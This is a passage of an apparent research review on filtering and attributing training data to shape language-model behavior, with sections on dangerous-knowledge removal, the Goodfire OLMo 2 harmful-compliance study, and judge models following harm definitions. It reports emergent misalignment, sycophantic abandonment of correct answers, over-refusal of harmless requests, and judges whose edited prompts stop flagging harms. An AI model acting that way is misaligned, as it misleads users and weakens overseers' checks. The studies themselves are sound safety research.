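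It is unclear how late developers can leave such decisions. When Tice and colleagues added their documents only in the last 1% of pretraining, the finished assistant chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. Because the difference is small, this result favors waiting. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), which measured resistance to attack, instead found benefits from introducing safety data earlier, at the start or a fifth of the way through.

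### Seven behaviors and a filter that mostly failed

If developers postpone the decision until fine-tuning, a behavior-driven filter might still remove whatever they dislike at that stage. Rosser and Lee expected it to. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, they describe trying it on seven behaviors:

- using bold type and other visible formatting
- giving both sides of a question
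- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal in politics
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese Communist Party
- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

They started from a version of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, that had finished mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected, higher-quality data. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the set its developers had used. For each behavior they wrote 100 test questions and a scoring guide, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers.

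Rosser and Lee then ranked the training documents by several methods: an influence-function method, an activation comparison modeled on Goodfire's, a probe, and a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, which scored each document from −5 to 5. They removed the top-ranked 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with a model trained after the same number of documents had been removed at random.

Removing documents at random worked about as well as filtering on almost every behavior. The most striking case was the model's habit of telling people that their feelings were valid. Only about 0.2% of the documents, roughly 50, paired "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". The filters removed 2,500 documents chosen for their influence on this habit, and the model did it as often as before. Filtering with a probe did seem to reduce talk of ethical frameworks, but that retrained model had barely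 become an assistant and scored like the original on every other behavior.

Two more experiments suggest that the ranking methods aren't the only problem. Rosser and Lee removed every bold marker from the training documents, a step that requires no attribution, and the share of answers with bold type didn't fall. They also fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, and it still leaned liberal and gave both sides.

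Refusal was different. Training on code alone didn't increase it. Removing the documents that the probe or the judge ranked highest reduced it, and adding such documents to the coding set brought it back.

The methods also worked when the bad data was a distinct set. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, into 6,000 ordinary conversations, and had each method remove half of the combined data.

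| Method | Share of removed documents that were bad advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 50% | 13.94% |
| Influence functions | 71% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.65% |
| Judge model | 97% | 0.00% |

The judge model, which only reads the text, did best, and the influence functions barely beat chance. The influence functions removed slightly more of the bad advice than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. Pan and colleagues saw the same kind of mismatch between Llama Guard 3 and attribution.

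Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures. Fine-tuning might teach the behaviors through faint traces spread across all the documents, so that no small set of documents is responsible. Or the model might already have learned the behaviors as parts of an assistant character, which almost any fine-tuning brings out. They lean toward the second explanation because mid-training had already exposed OLMo 3 to assistant-style text, and for most of the behaviors, just starting the model's reasoning with "Okay" made it act more like the fine-tuned version. When they repeated two of the experiments on a checkpoint from before mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, particularly for validating feelings.

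Their setup was small, however. They trained only a low-rank adapter, a modest set of added parameters, and left the original parameters fixed. The resulting model gave a usable assistant's answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published version of OLMo 3, and that many poor answers could hide a real effect. Light fine-tuning may also mostly bring out what a model already contains, while training on the full dataset could teach it more and give a filter more to remove. The experiment leaves open whether a political lean can be filtered out, but it shows that developers should compare a filter's results with those of random removal before reporting success.

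### Dangerous knowledge

The best evidence for deletion concerns dangerous knowledge rather than contested speech. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) aimed to train a model without knowledge of the biology behind weapons. Removing that knowledge matters most for open models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain, because a few hundred steps of further training can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining. That may be tolerable for insults or political opinions, since it lets each user decide again what counts as harmful, but it is disastrous for biological weapons.

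The team's content filter used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, and in some versions a classifier then checked the flagged ones. This removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on questions that serve as a safe proxy for dangerous knowledge. On four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, a filtered model answered 34% correctly and an unfiltered one 44%. On a version that hid the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On a broad test of general knowledge, filtered and unfiltered models differed by only one point. The filtered models then withstood 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

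In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. They removed medical content, as a harmless substitute for something dangerous, by deleting individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so a model doesn't always need to know a subject to decline to discuss it.

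O'Brien and colleagues admit that the filter they used to delete training data probably made many mistakes. It removed a report on oil prices, a question about protecting software from copying, and a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament, which mentioned that Covid-19 had ended the tournament early. Models trained on the filtered data could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt.

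That last point is a weakness for an open model, but a company that keeps its model on its own servers can benefit from it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a database of the missing material, so that a virologist could consult it but an anonymous stranger couldn't. Deleting knowledge from the training data therefore doesn't have to keep it from every later user, which is the best answer to the main objection to deletion.

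To explore why removal worked here but backfired for Maini and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues retested two of those earlier models. The filtered one was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and much easier to corrupt with a prompt full of examples of compliance. They suggest that filtering can remove knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the data, but not propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, which a model can show without any specific knowledge.

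### Where it matters most who decides

The split between knowledge and propensity doesn't fit all the results. Refusal is a propensity, but Rosser and Lee could filter it. Tice and colleagues cut bad choices by almost a third through deletion alone. It seems to matter more whether a behavior comes from a limited set of documents that somebody can find. Facts about pathogens, refusals and planted financial advice come from such documents, but a liberal lean that appears after training on only code does not.

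On this evidence, who decides matters most for dangerous knowledge, because the filter works, its effects last, and people who download the model can't easily reverse them. Whoever sets the filter's boundary will decide how much virology a student can learn from an open model. O'Brien and colleagues took their boundary from an existing benchmark and say they didn't tackle the problem of where it should lie.

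A filter can make a model refuse more or less often. Goodfire's success with OLMo 2 involved much the same behavior. A developer could instead use the same tools to find and delete the examples that teach a model to refuse questions about contraception or weapons.

Whole subjects may also belong near the top of the list. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content from the pretraining data and promises tailored filters for other harms later. Sexual content was one of the areas in which OpenAI's participants most often disagreed with its rules, and deleting it before pretraining leaves them nothing to adjust afterwards.

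Who picks the target outputs for a fine-tuning filter may matter little for political lean, even-handedness and tone. A government could order a company to remove a liberal lean from its fine-tuning data, and the company could delete thousands of documents in good faith without changing the model's lean. People who want a say over these traits would do better to ask what goes into mid-training and which examples the developer adds.

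## How the choice of target outputs changes what is removed

Where a filter can change a model's behavior, the dispute over who should pick the target outputs matters most if different choosers would remove very different examples. If a developer, a regulator and a panel of users would all delete nearly the same ones, they could leave the choice to whoever can make it at the lowest cost.

The most useful case is Goodfire's work on OLMo 2, because the harm arose in an ordinary training run without anyone planting it. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared the 7-billion-parameter model from just before preference training with the version from just after it. Both versions refused certain harmful requests when they stood alone, but the later one often complied when the user added a minor formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The effect was stronger in a 32-billion-parameter version.

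### From 8,000 prompts to one direction

To build the target, Xiao and Aranguri had Grok 4 write 8,000 prompts covering 20 categories of harm, each with 20 subcategories. They attached one to three of 12 handwritten formatting instructions to each prompt. Both versions of OLMo 2 then answered every prompt 100 times with the instructions and 100 times without, and GPT-5-mini scored the answers for toxicity from 0 to 100. The researchers kept a prompt only if the later version scored above zero with the instructions and zero without them, and the earlier version scored zero both ways. 150 prompts passed, fewer than 2%.

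This selection determined much of what counted as harmful. It excluded harmful behavior that the model already showed before preference training, and harmful behavior that it showed without a formatting instruction. The researchers also didn't keep the 20 categories in proportion, so a category in which the model rarely produced harmful outputs would carry little weight.

The researchers averaged the changes in activations over the 150 prompts to get a single probe, and ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by their cosine similarity to it. They then tried three ways of changing the data and retrained the model each time.

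| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

Swapping is a stronger step than removing because it teaches the model the opposite lesson, so a badly chosen target does more damage. The swap also slightly lowered the model's score on school mathematics.

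### Both ends of the ranking

In one of the five top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer is a poem that mocks a public figure's looks, and the rejected answer is a refusal on the grounds that mocking anyone's appearance is disrespectful. The pair's cosine with the probe is 0.58, almost the highest in the dataset. Some people would agree with the refusal, but others would point out that rude verse about the powerful is a very old form of political speech, and that a model that won't write it is less useful to them.

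The pairs at the other end reward refusals, which the probe scores as the opposite of the harm. They include the refusal to write a sarcastic review of a children's show and a refusal to write a police anime scene with a crossdressing male character. The accepted answer in the anime pair cites concerns about depicting crossdressing in potentially harmful or exploitative contexts. That pair has a cosine of −0.58.

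A panel of people who crossdress might well call that refusal the harmful output, because it treats a character's clothes as dangerous. If they made such refusals the target, and the new probe pointed in exactly the opposite direction to the old one, every cosine would change sign but keep its size. This pair would then score 0.58 and rank about as high as the mocking poem did before. A real panel's probe wouldn't be an exact opposite, but this case shows how far an example can move in the ranking when the target changes.

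Goodfire's account of over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests, is inconsistent. Goodfire reports in the main text that filtering did not hurt the model's performance on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but reports in the appendix that both removing and swapping slightly increased over-refusal. Both can be true if the increase was very small. A small increase is to be expected, because the filter deletes pairs that reward compliance and keeps pairs that reward refusing to write a TV review.

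### Whose mistake was it?

Goodfire says the top-ranked pairs often appear "mislabeled", because the accepted answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses. To build the dataset, the Allen Institute for AI had several models from a pool of 20 answer each prompt, then had GPT-4o grade the answers against a rubric. It labeled the answer with the highest grade as accepted and a random one of the rest as rejected.

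GPT-4o preferred the mocking poem to the refusal. That is an error only if the refusal was the better answer, and people disagree about that. When the researchers removed or swapped the pair, they replaced GPT-4o's judgment with one derived from Grok 4's prompts and GPT-5-mini's scores. People designed both procedures, but neither required anyone to read the pair and say which answer was better.

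The researchers also asked which of the 20 source models were most responsible. For each model, they calculated the share of its accepted answers that fell among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, and they picked the four models with the highest shares. They did this with four rankings, two from probes and two from GPT-5-mini, and each ranking produced a different set of four models.

The disagreement between the two probe rankings is the more surprising one, because both used the same 150 prompts and the same activations. They differed only in how they combined the targets. One compared each training pair with the average of the target vectors, and the other with whichever target vector it matched best:

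$$\cos(\bar v, h_z) \quad \text{or} \quad \max_i \cos(v_i, h_z)$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector for target $i$, $\bar v$ is the average over all targets, and $h_z$ is the vector for training pair $z$. Suppose nine of ten targets point along (1, 0) and the tenth along (0, 1), so the average is (0.9, 0.1). A training pair that points the same way as the tenth target scores 0.11 against the average and 1.00 on its best match. A pair halfway between the two directions, at (0.6, 0.6), scores 0.78 against the average and 0.71 on its best match. The halfway pair therefore ranks first when pairs are scored against the average, and the order reverses when they are scored by best match.

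Averaging works a little like majority rule, so an unusual harm has almost no effect on what is removed. Using the best match works more like a rule that removes whatever any one panel flags. In this study, the best-match version identified the most effective set of four models to drop. A panel that chose the targets would also need a say in this step, or averaging could cancel out the contributions of its minority members.

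### One judge model in three jobs

GPT-5-mini scored the answers used to choose the 150 prompts that would define the harm. It also decided which requests in a collection of real chat logs were harmful enough to serve as test prompts, and it graded the retrained models' answers to them. If GPT-5-mini failed to recognize some kind of harm, the error would affect all three steps, and readers couldn't detect it from the reported 63%.

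An invented example shows how such a figure could overstate the drop in harmful answers, by an amount that depends on which answers were removed. Suppose a judge model flags 40 of 100 answers, and people would call 30 of those harmful and 10 merely crude. The judge misses another 20 that people would call harmful, so people would count 50 harmful answers in total. After filtering, the judge flags 15, a fall of 62.5%, and the 20 it missed are still there. If filtering removed all 10 crude answers and 15 harmful ones, people would count 35 harmful answers, a fall of 30%. If it removed 25 harmful answers and no crude ones, they would count 25, a fall of 50%.

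The result still deserves some weight. The prompts behind the probe came from Grok 4 and the test prompts from real users, so the filter did more than suppress its own examples. The researchers also had GPT-5-mini, the same model that did the grading, rank the training pairs directly by toxicity. If the test had measured only agreement with the grader, this ranking should have won. It did better than the probe when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000.

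So the filter reduced something that GPT-5-mini detects in new answers. More grades from GPT-5-mini can't establish whether people would call it harm, but a modest number of human grades could. Rastogi and colleagues paid 45 cents per rating for images. At that rate, having five people each grade 500 answers would cost about $1,100.

### Changing the target and nothing else

Goodfire filtered with one definition of the harm, so its results can't show what another definition would have removed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, varied the definition on purpose. They define the influence of training example $k$ on the model's behavior for a question $q$ as

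$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta_k) - B(q;\theta)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\theta_k$ for the parameters after a specified change to example $k$, and $B$ for whatever number stands in for the behavior. The expectation averages over randomness in training. Researchers usually blame approximation error when attribution methods disagree. In a small image classifier, Li and colleagues could compute the effect of one training step exactly, and rankings still differed when they changed $B$. With no approximation involved, the methods were giving correct answers to different questions.

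They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on school science questions and planted some wrong answers and some explanations that didn't match the question. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how well it put the planted examples at the top. The rankings scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding wrong answers when the target was the model's final answer, but between 0.11 and 0.13 when the target was its explanation. The explanation was the better target for finding mismatched explanations. Gradient similarity scored 0.60 with that target and 0.24 with one based on the answer.

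People who disagree about harm often disagree in a similar way. Someone who cares whether medical advice is correct and someone who cares whether it is condescending are judging different aspects of the same output. On this evidence, a filter aimed at one aspect can miss most of the examples responsible for the other. The experiment has an advantage over real disputes, though, because Li and colleagues planted the two faults in separate examples.

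The target can also determine whether filtering works. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, applied Goodfire's probe method to a different behavior in OLMo 3, abandoning a correct answer because the user objects. Preference training had raised the rate of this behavior from 12% to 32%. They removed up to 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs, twice as many as in the OLMo 2 study, and the rate did not fall.

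A filter would have found almost nothing in the data. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting the model, and the model gave in to none of the corrections. The behavior seems to come from which models wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, a large model that often gives in wrote the accepted answer and a small one that rarely does wrote the rejected answer. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels on those pairs and trained on them, the rate of giving in dropped to 0.6%. A panel that targeted this behavior would need to change how the developer produces training data, because deleting examples would not help.

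### Bad career advice

Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, found a case in which the choice of target made little difference. For *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, they fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. The model became misaligned in general, giving misaligned answers to 44 unrelated questions about 45% of the time. They then removed a fifth of the examples, chosen by several methods, and retrained the model 12 times for each condition.

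| Advice removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard's ratings of how bad examples are poorly predict which ones do the most damage, and a careful reader might not do much better. One of the most influential examples tells someone to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. The influential examples tend to be more clearly wrong and more confident, but selecting data on those qualities had less effect than selecting by influence.

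A five-point drop is small for losing a fifth of the data, and deleting the wrong fifth caused a larger change. A regulator who ordered a company to remove the advice that sounds least competent could easily make the model worse.

The researchers defined the target using the model's own answers to the test questions, weighted by scores from another judge model, Qwen 3 32B. The three groups of questions cover everyday problems, the model's outlook on the world, and safety. Some questions ask what to do about an unhelpful boyfriend, and others ask what the model would do as ruler of the world. Rankings built from one group worked nearly as well on the other groups, and using half of the questions worked as well as using all of them. If three panels had each picked a different group, deleting the data ranked by their questions would have had much the same effect.

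This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' results, probably because the behaviors differ. Emergent misalignment appears to be one general change that shows up in many kinds of answer, so tracing any of those answers will lead to the training data that caused it. Wrong answers and mismatched explanations, by contrast, came from separate training examples. Who picks the target outputs should therefore matter most when the people who might pick them would choose harms with separate causes in the training data, and nobody can tell from the outputs alone whether the causes are separate.

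Which examples mattered also depended on the model. Two training runs of the same model produced rankings of the examples with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and it was sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo 3 with another model's ranking usually worked less well than using its own. Even if a government or panel issued a standard set of target outputs, the documents to delete would still differ between models.

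The circularity in the OLMo 2 case also appears here, since Qwen 3 32B helped define the target and then graded the result. The researchers compared its scores with those of GPT-4.1-mini and found a correlation of about 0.9, which makes a quirk of one model a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a bias that both models share.

### Aiming at a concept

People might avoid arguing over sample outputs if they could name the trait they object to. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) offer a way to do this in *Concept Influence*. They object to sample outputs on technical grounds, because attribution tends to match the outputs' wording. In one test, a model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. Influence functions traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

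Their method replaces the gradient of the loss on that answer with the gradient of a concept's strength inside the model:

$$I_v(z) = \nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1} g_z, \qquad f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$$

The vector $v$ is the direction for the concept, $a(x)$ is the model's activations on a test input $x$, and $H$ and $g_z$ are the Hessian and the training gradient, as in ordinary influence functions. When the concept was "evil", the same violent answer was traced to training examples about slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories, crime, and criticism of society.

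In four datasets with equal shares of good and bad examples, removing the data that this method ranked highest lowered the model's "evil" score more than removing the data that influence functions chose. The two methods ranked the data quite differently, with scores that correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on most of the datasets, although both were used to find the source of the same misbehavior.

Kowal and colleagues also tried the approach on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, 2% to 3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score, as rated by a judge model, from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. They then used a plain probe, which runs more than 20 times faster than influence functions, to pick the 5% of the data least associated with evil. Training on that 5% alone gave the same instruction-following score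 and an evil score of 0.8. The filter therefore reduced the evil score by only 1.5 points while discarding 95% of the human-written data.

Naming a concept shifts the disagreement to the choice of sample outputs used to build the probe. A panel would quickly approve the word "evil", since almost everyone is against it, but someone still has to choose the samples, and that choice is less visible to the public. In the revenge test, the examples about slavery came almost entirely from the planted bad data, whereas much of the writing about slavery in an ordinary collection of web pages is history.

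A concept can also pick out text that has little to do with the behavior. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features inside four models that control emergent misalignment. Strengthening one of them made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the ones that activated such features most strongly, and found stories about villains, domination and characters who do harm. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content did once a model had turned it into questions and answers.

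A filter that targeted these features might therefore remove much of the web fiction about villains and leave the behavior in place. This isn't certain, because the models presumably acquired the features during pretraining, and fine-tuning on a few documents is a poor substitute for pretraining. But a developer should retrain and check before concluding that the fiction caused the behavior.

### Letting a person check the list

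Another way to limit the target's influence is to have a person review the deletions. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* compared score-based removal with removal reviewed by a person. Its target was a simple formula that predicts refusals from 75 features inside the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, the researchers estimated how one training step would change the formula.

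The estimates showed odd side effects. One example, which teaches the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog, strengthened the formula's link between violent scenes and refusal, as intended. It also strengthened the link between requests to describe religious and ethnic groups and refusal, and the link between questions about copyright permission and compliance. Examples became candidates for removal if their main effects did not seem to serve their purpose. The researchers tested each resulting model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and a judge model classified the answers. The reported rates correspond to these counts.

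| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned on all 200 examples | 3 | 38 |
| After score-based removal | 4 | 36 |
| After human-reviewed removal | 4 | 28 |

Score-based removal had little effect. Human review prevented eight more needless refusals than the score did, without leading to more harmful answers. The original model still made fewer total mistakes (30) than any fine-tuned model, the best of which made 32. Someone who thinks answering a harmful request is much worse than refusing a harmless one will prefer the human-reviewed model, while someone who thinks the reverse will prefer the original.

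The evidence for human review is weak. The researchers trained each model once, didn't compare the results with those from removing examples at random, and used overlapping prompts to choose the examples and to test the models. The two versions also had different numbers of examples removed. One primary rater supplied the labels, and a second rater only partly agreed with them, so another reviewer would probably have produced a different list.

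The study also includes a small test of how changing the target affects the ranking. Rankings based on two different sets of harmful requests had a correlation of 0.86. The correlation was lower, between 0.63 and 0.72, when one ranking was based only on harmful requests and the other on a mix of harmful and harmless requests. A developer who worries about needless refusals would want the mix, and would get a noticeably different ranking.

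### An experiment with different groups

These studies all varied the measure, the model or the method, but none varied who chose the target outputs. The direct test would be to filter the same data several times, each time with targets chosen by a different group.

Researchers could test this with the public OLMo 2 preference data. They could collect a few thousand of the model's answers and ask each of several groups to choose 150 as target outputs. The groups might be a developer's safety staff, a cross-section of adults and a panel of disabled people, with GPT-5-mini as a comparison. For each group, the researchers would build a probe from its choices, remove the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest and retrain the model. Every group would then grade answers from every retrained model, without knowing which model produced each answer, on prompts not used to choose targets.

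Let $R_{gh}$ be the fall in answers that group $h$ considers harmful after filtering with group $g$'s targets. The important comparison is between $R_{hh}$ and $R_{gh}$. If disabled people see a fall of 60% with their own targets and 55% with the safety staff's, they have little reason to insist on choosing the targets. If the second figure is only 10%, they have a very good reason. Each group grades all the models, so no group's targets can come out ahead just because that group graded the results.

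Comparing the lists of deleted pairs would also help show how much the choice of group matters. Two unrelated lists of 30,000 pairs out of 378,000 would share about 2,400 by chance, or 8%. But some of the difference between groups will come from the particular people in them, as the disagreement among raters of the same background suggests. The researchers should split each group in half at random and filter with each half's targets separately. The choice of group matters only to the extent that lists from different groups overlap less than lists from two halves of the same group. They would also need several training runs for each condition, a comparison with random removal, and a second model, because rankings carry over poorly from one model to another.

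When every group selects from the same pool of answers, whoever wrote the prompts has an advantage. A blind person can't mark as harmful an answer that tells them to touch a hot pan if nobody asked the model about cooking without sight. In a second version of the experiment, each group should write its own prompts.

None of this would be expensive for a large developer. The vectors for the training pairs don't depend on the target, so the researchers would compute them only once. Goodfire did this in about 12 hours on one H100 chip, for about $30. To rank the pairs for each new group, the researchers would only need to compute new cosines. Most of the money would go to retraining the models and paying the participants.

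How much the deletions overlap will probably depend on which behaviors each group targets. Every pair at both ends of the OLMo 2 ranking is about complying or refusing, which suggests that the probe found one broad direction. Groups that choose different examples of a model complying with a bad request will therefore probably delete many of the same pairs. Groups that object to pity, stereotypes or needless refusals will probably delete different ones, and for some of those behaviors they may find, as Blank and colleagues did, that no list of deletions helps.

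## Whether judge models apply the definition of harm they are given

A panel can choose 150 target outputs by hand, but nobody can read every answer a developer collects in testing, so judge models do most of the grading, using a written definition of harm. That definition may be a company's policy, a legal standard or a list of principles that citizens voted on, but it can shape the filter only if the judge model follows it. For example, if the judge gives the same verdicts whether or not the definition covers sexual content, the decision to include or exclude it has no effect on the filter.

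Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judge models in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. Ten were general-purpose, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, which Goodfire used as the grader in its OLMo 2 study. The other three, including Llama Guard 4, were fine-tuned to evaluate safety.

One of the test sets has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean or Japanese. Professional annotators labeled each request by topic and severity, which let the researchers work out the right verdict under any definition built from those labels. The base definition covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. For most of these topics, neutral information counts as safe and anything more severe counts as unsafe.

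The researchers measured steerability, the share of verdicts that change when the definition does. For judge $j$, an old definition $s$ and a new one $s'$, it is

$$\text{Steer}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f_j(x_i \mid s') \neq f_j(x_i \mid s)\}$$

where $f_j(x_i \mid s)$ is the judge's verdict on item $x_i$ under definition $s$, and the bracket counts 1 whenever the two verdicts differ. The ideal value is not 100%. It is the share of items that the two definitions treat differently.

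### With a definition and without one

When the researchers left the definition out of the prompt, the judges' average accuracy changed by at most 0.02 and, if anything, rose slightly. This isn't alarming by itself, because the base definition resembles those of the large AI companies and the models had probably learned something close to it in training. But the result means that a developer who checks a judge against human labels under an ordinary definition can't tell whether the judge used the definition at all.

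The researchers then gave the judges two new definitions of harm. One makes every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. The other makes any mention of a listed topic unsafe, including a question about where to find resources on self-harm. On the multilingual requests, these definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%.

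The judges could follow odd instructions in other settings. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges classified more than 95% of a set of sports texts correctly. They also used explanations of slang that had appeared after their training. But when the researchers applied the sports rule to the multilingual requests, all of which are safe under that rule, the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of them wrong. The difficulty seems to arise when an instruction conflicts with what a model has already learned about safety.

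The researchers therefore removed any mention of safety from the prompt. They asked the judges to sort requests into classes 1 and 2, defined by the same rules as before, and steerability more than doubled. However, the steerability measure counts every changed verdict, including changes for the worse. The table gives the judges' average balanced accuracy on the multilingual set, where guessing would score 50%.

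| New definition | What the judge graded | Safe or unsafe | Class 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | Requests | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | Requests with answers | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Any mention unsafe | Requests | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Any mention unsafe | Requests with answers | 68.4% | 49.4% |

A behavior-driven filter grades answers, so the second and fourth rows matter most. In those rows, the new labels either had no effect or lowered the judges' accuracy to chance. On the two other datasets, relabeling raised accuracy on answers by two to seven points. A developer who wants to use relabeling has to test it on their own material.

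Alloula and colleagues conclude that people who intend to apply their own policy will end up applying the policy of a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced models. The evidence that the policy is a lab's is indirect, because it rests on how well the judges did with no definition. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable judges and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. Steerability had no clear relation to accuracy under the ordinary definition.

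The researchers also warn that a more adaptable judge is more vulnerable to incorrect or irrelevant information. Anyone who could edit its prompt could stop it from flagging a whole category of harm. If a judge's prompt forbids only ball sports, the experiment would count it as a mistake for the judge to refuse to call a request for child abuse images safe, but many developers would want the judge to refuse.

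### Twelve wordings of one definition

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) found that a judge that barely responds to a new definition can still give inconsistent verdicts under a fixed one. Zhang wrote 12 judge prompts around a single definition, under which an answer is harmful if it gives specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behavior. Some prompts asked the judge to break the answer into separate claims, some cast the judge as an experienced safety expert, and each combination came in three phrasings. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used all 12 prompts to grade six models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test.

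The measured share of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the evaluation prompt. The prompt's wording affected the rate more than the claim-by-claim method or the expert role did. A prompt beginning "Perform claim-level analysis of AI responses to assess potential harmfulness" produced a rate of 17.8%, while one beginning "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level" produced 35.1%. The rates for GPT-4.1 varied much less, from 3.2% to 5.2%.

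Most of the variation came from copyright requests. The share of copyright answers that the judge called harmful varied by 39.6 points depending on the wording. The share for harassment didn't change, but this isn't very reassuring because the judge found no harmful answers in that category under any wording. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate ranged from about 5.7% to 17.6%. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the set, so they could account for about 10 points of that 12-point range, and no other category could account for even one.

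Zhang had no human labels to show whether any of the 12 prompts produce wrong verdicts, and concludes that safety tests of this kind are underspecified, not that they are inaccurate. A definition is underspecified when opposite verdicts on a case are both compatible with it, whereas a judge makes an error when the definition settles the case and the judge gets it wrong. Zhang's definition works well enough for a request for bomb instructions. But if someone asks for the lyrics of a song and the model writes a close paraphrase, it isn't clear whether the answer contains "actionable information" or whether a paraphrase counts as copying. The judge has to decide these points itself, and a slight change of phrasing seems to be enough to change its decision. Some of the variation may still be plain inconsistency, which only human labels could separate out.

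Alloula and colleagues also tried three rewordings of their prompt and found that most judges' accuracy held steady. The results conflict less than they appear to, because accuracy can stay the same while different items get the wrong verdict, and because Alloula and colleagues' definition didn't cover copyright.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied such gaps in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. In their example, two chatbots explain how to get to campus. The first answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the second is short and picks one option. A rubric that rewards all four qualities without saying how much each counts can't rank the answers. If $x$ is the first answer's scores minus the second's on each criterion, and $w$ is the weights, the rubric supports the first answer only if $w^\top x > 0$ for every set of weights it allows. Here, one permitted set makes the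 first answer win by 0.70 to 0.30, and another makes it lose by the same margin.

A judge model that names a winner when its criteria conflict has added a value judgment of its own. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, named a winner without stating its premise in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. The researchers also explicitly told six smaller models to withhold a verdict whenever the criteria conflicted, and not to count which answer won on more criteria. The models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of conflicts. Whenever they chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the order of the answers, it was the one that won on more criteria.

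Reasoning models almost never broke the rule when they received the scores as plain symbols. Better models are therefore better at following a rule, but they have no rule to follow when nobody has written down how to make a trade-off. A judge prompt that used OpenAI's five values would leave the same kind of trade-off unspecified.

### Changing the policy and changing only its words

A good judge should respond to a real change of policy and ignore a change of wording. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested both, using records of what AI agents had done. They reworded a safety policy in ways that three annotators unanimously agreed had kept its meaning. Because a judge may change its mind even when it sees the same prompt again, they subtracted that background rate:

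$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

They also switched from a strict policy to a lenient one that covered the same risks.

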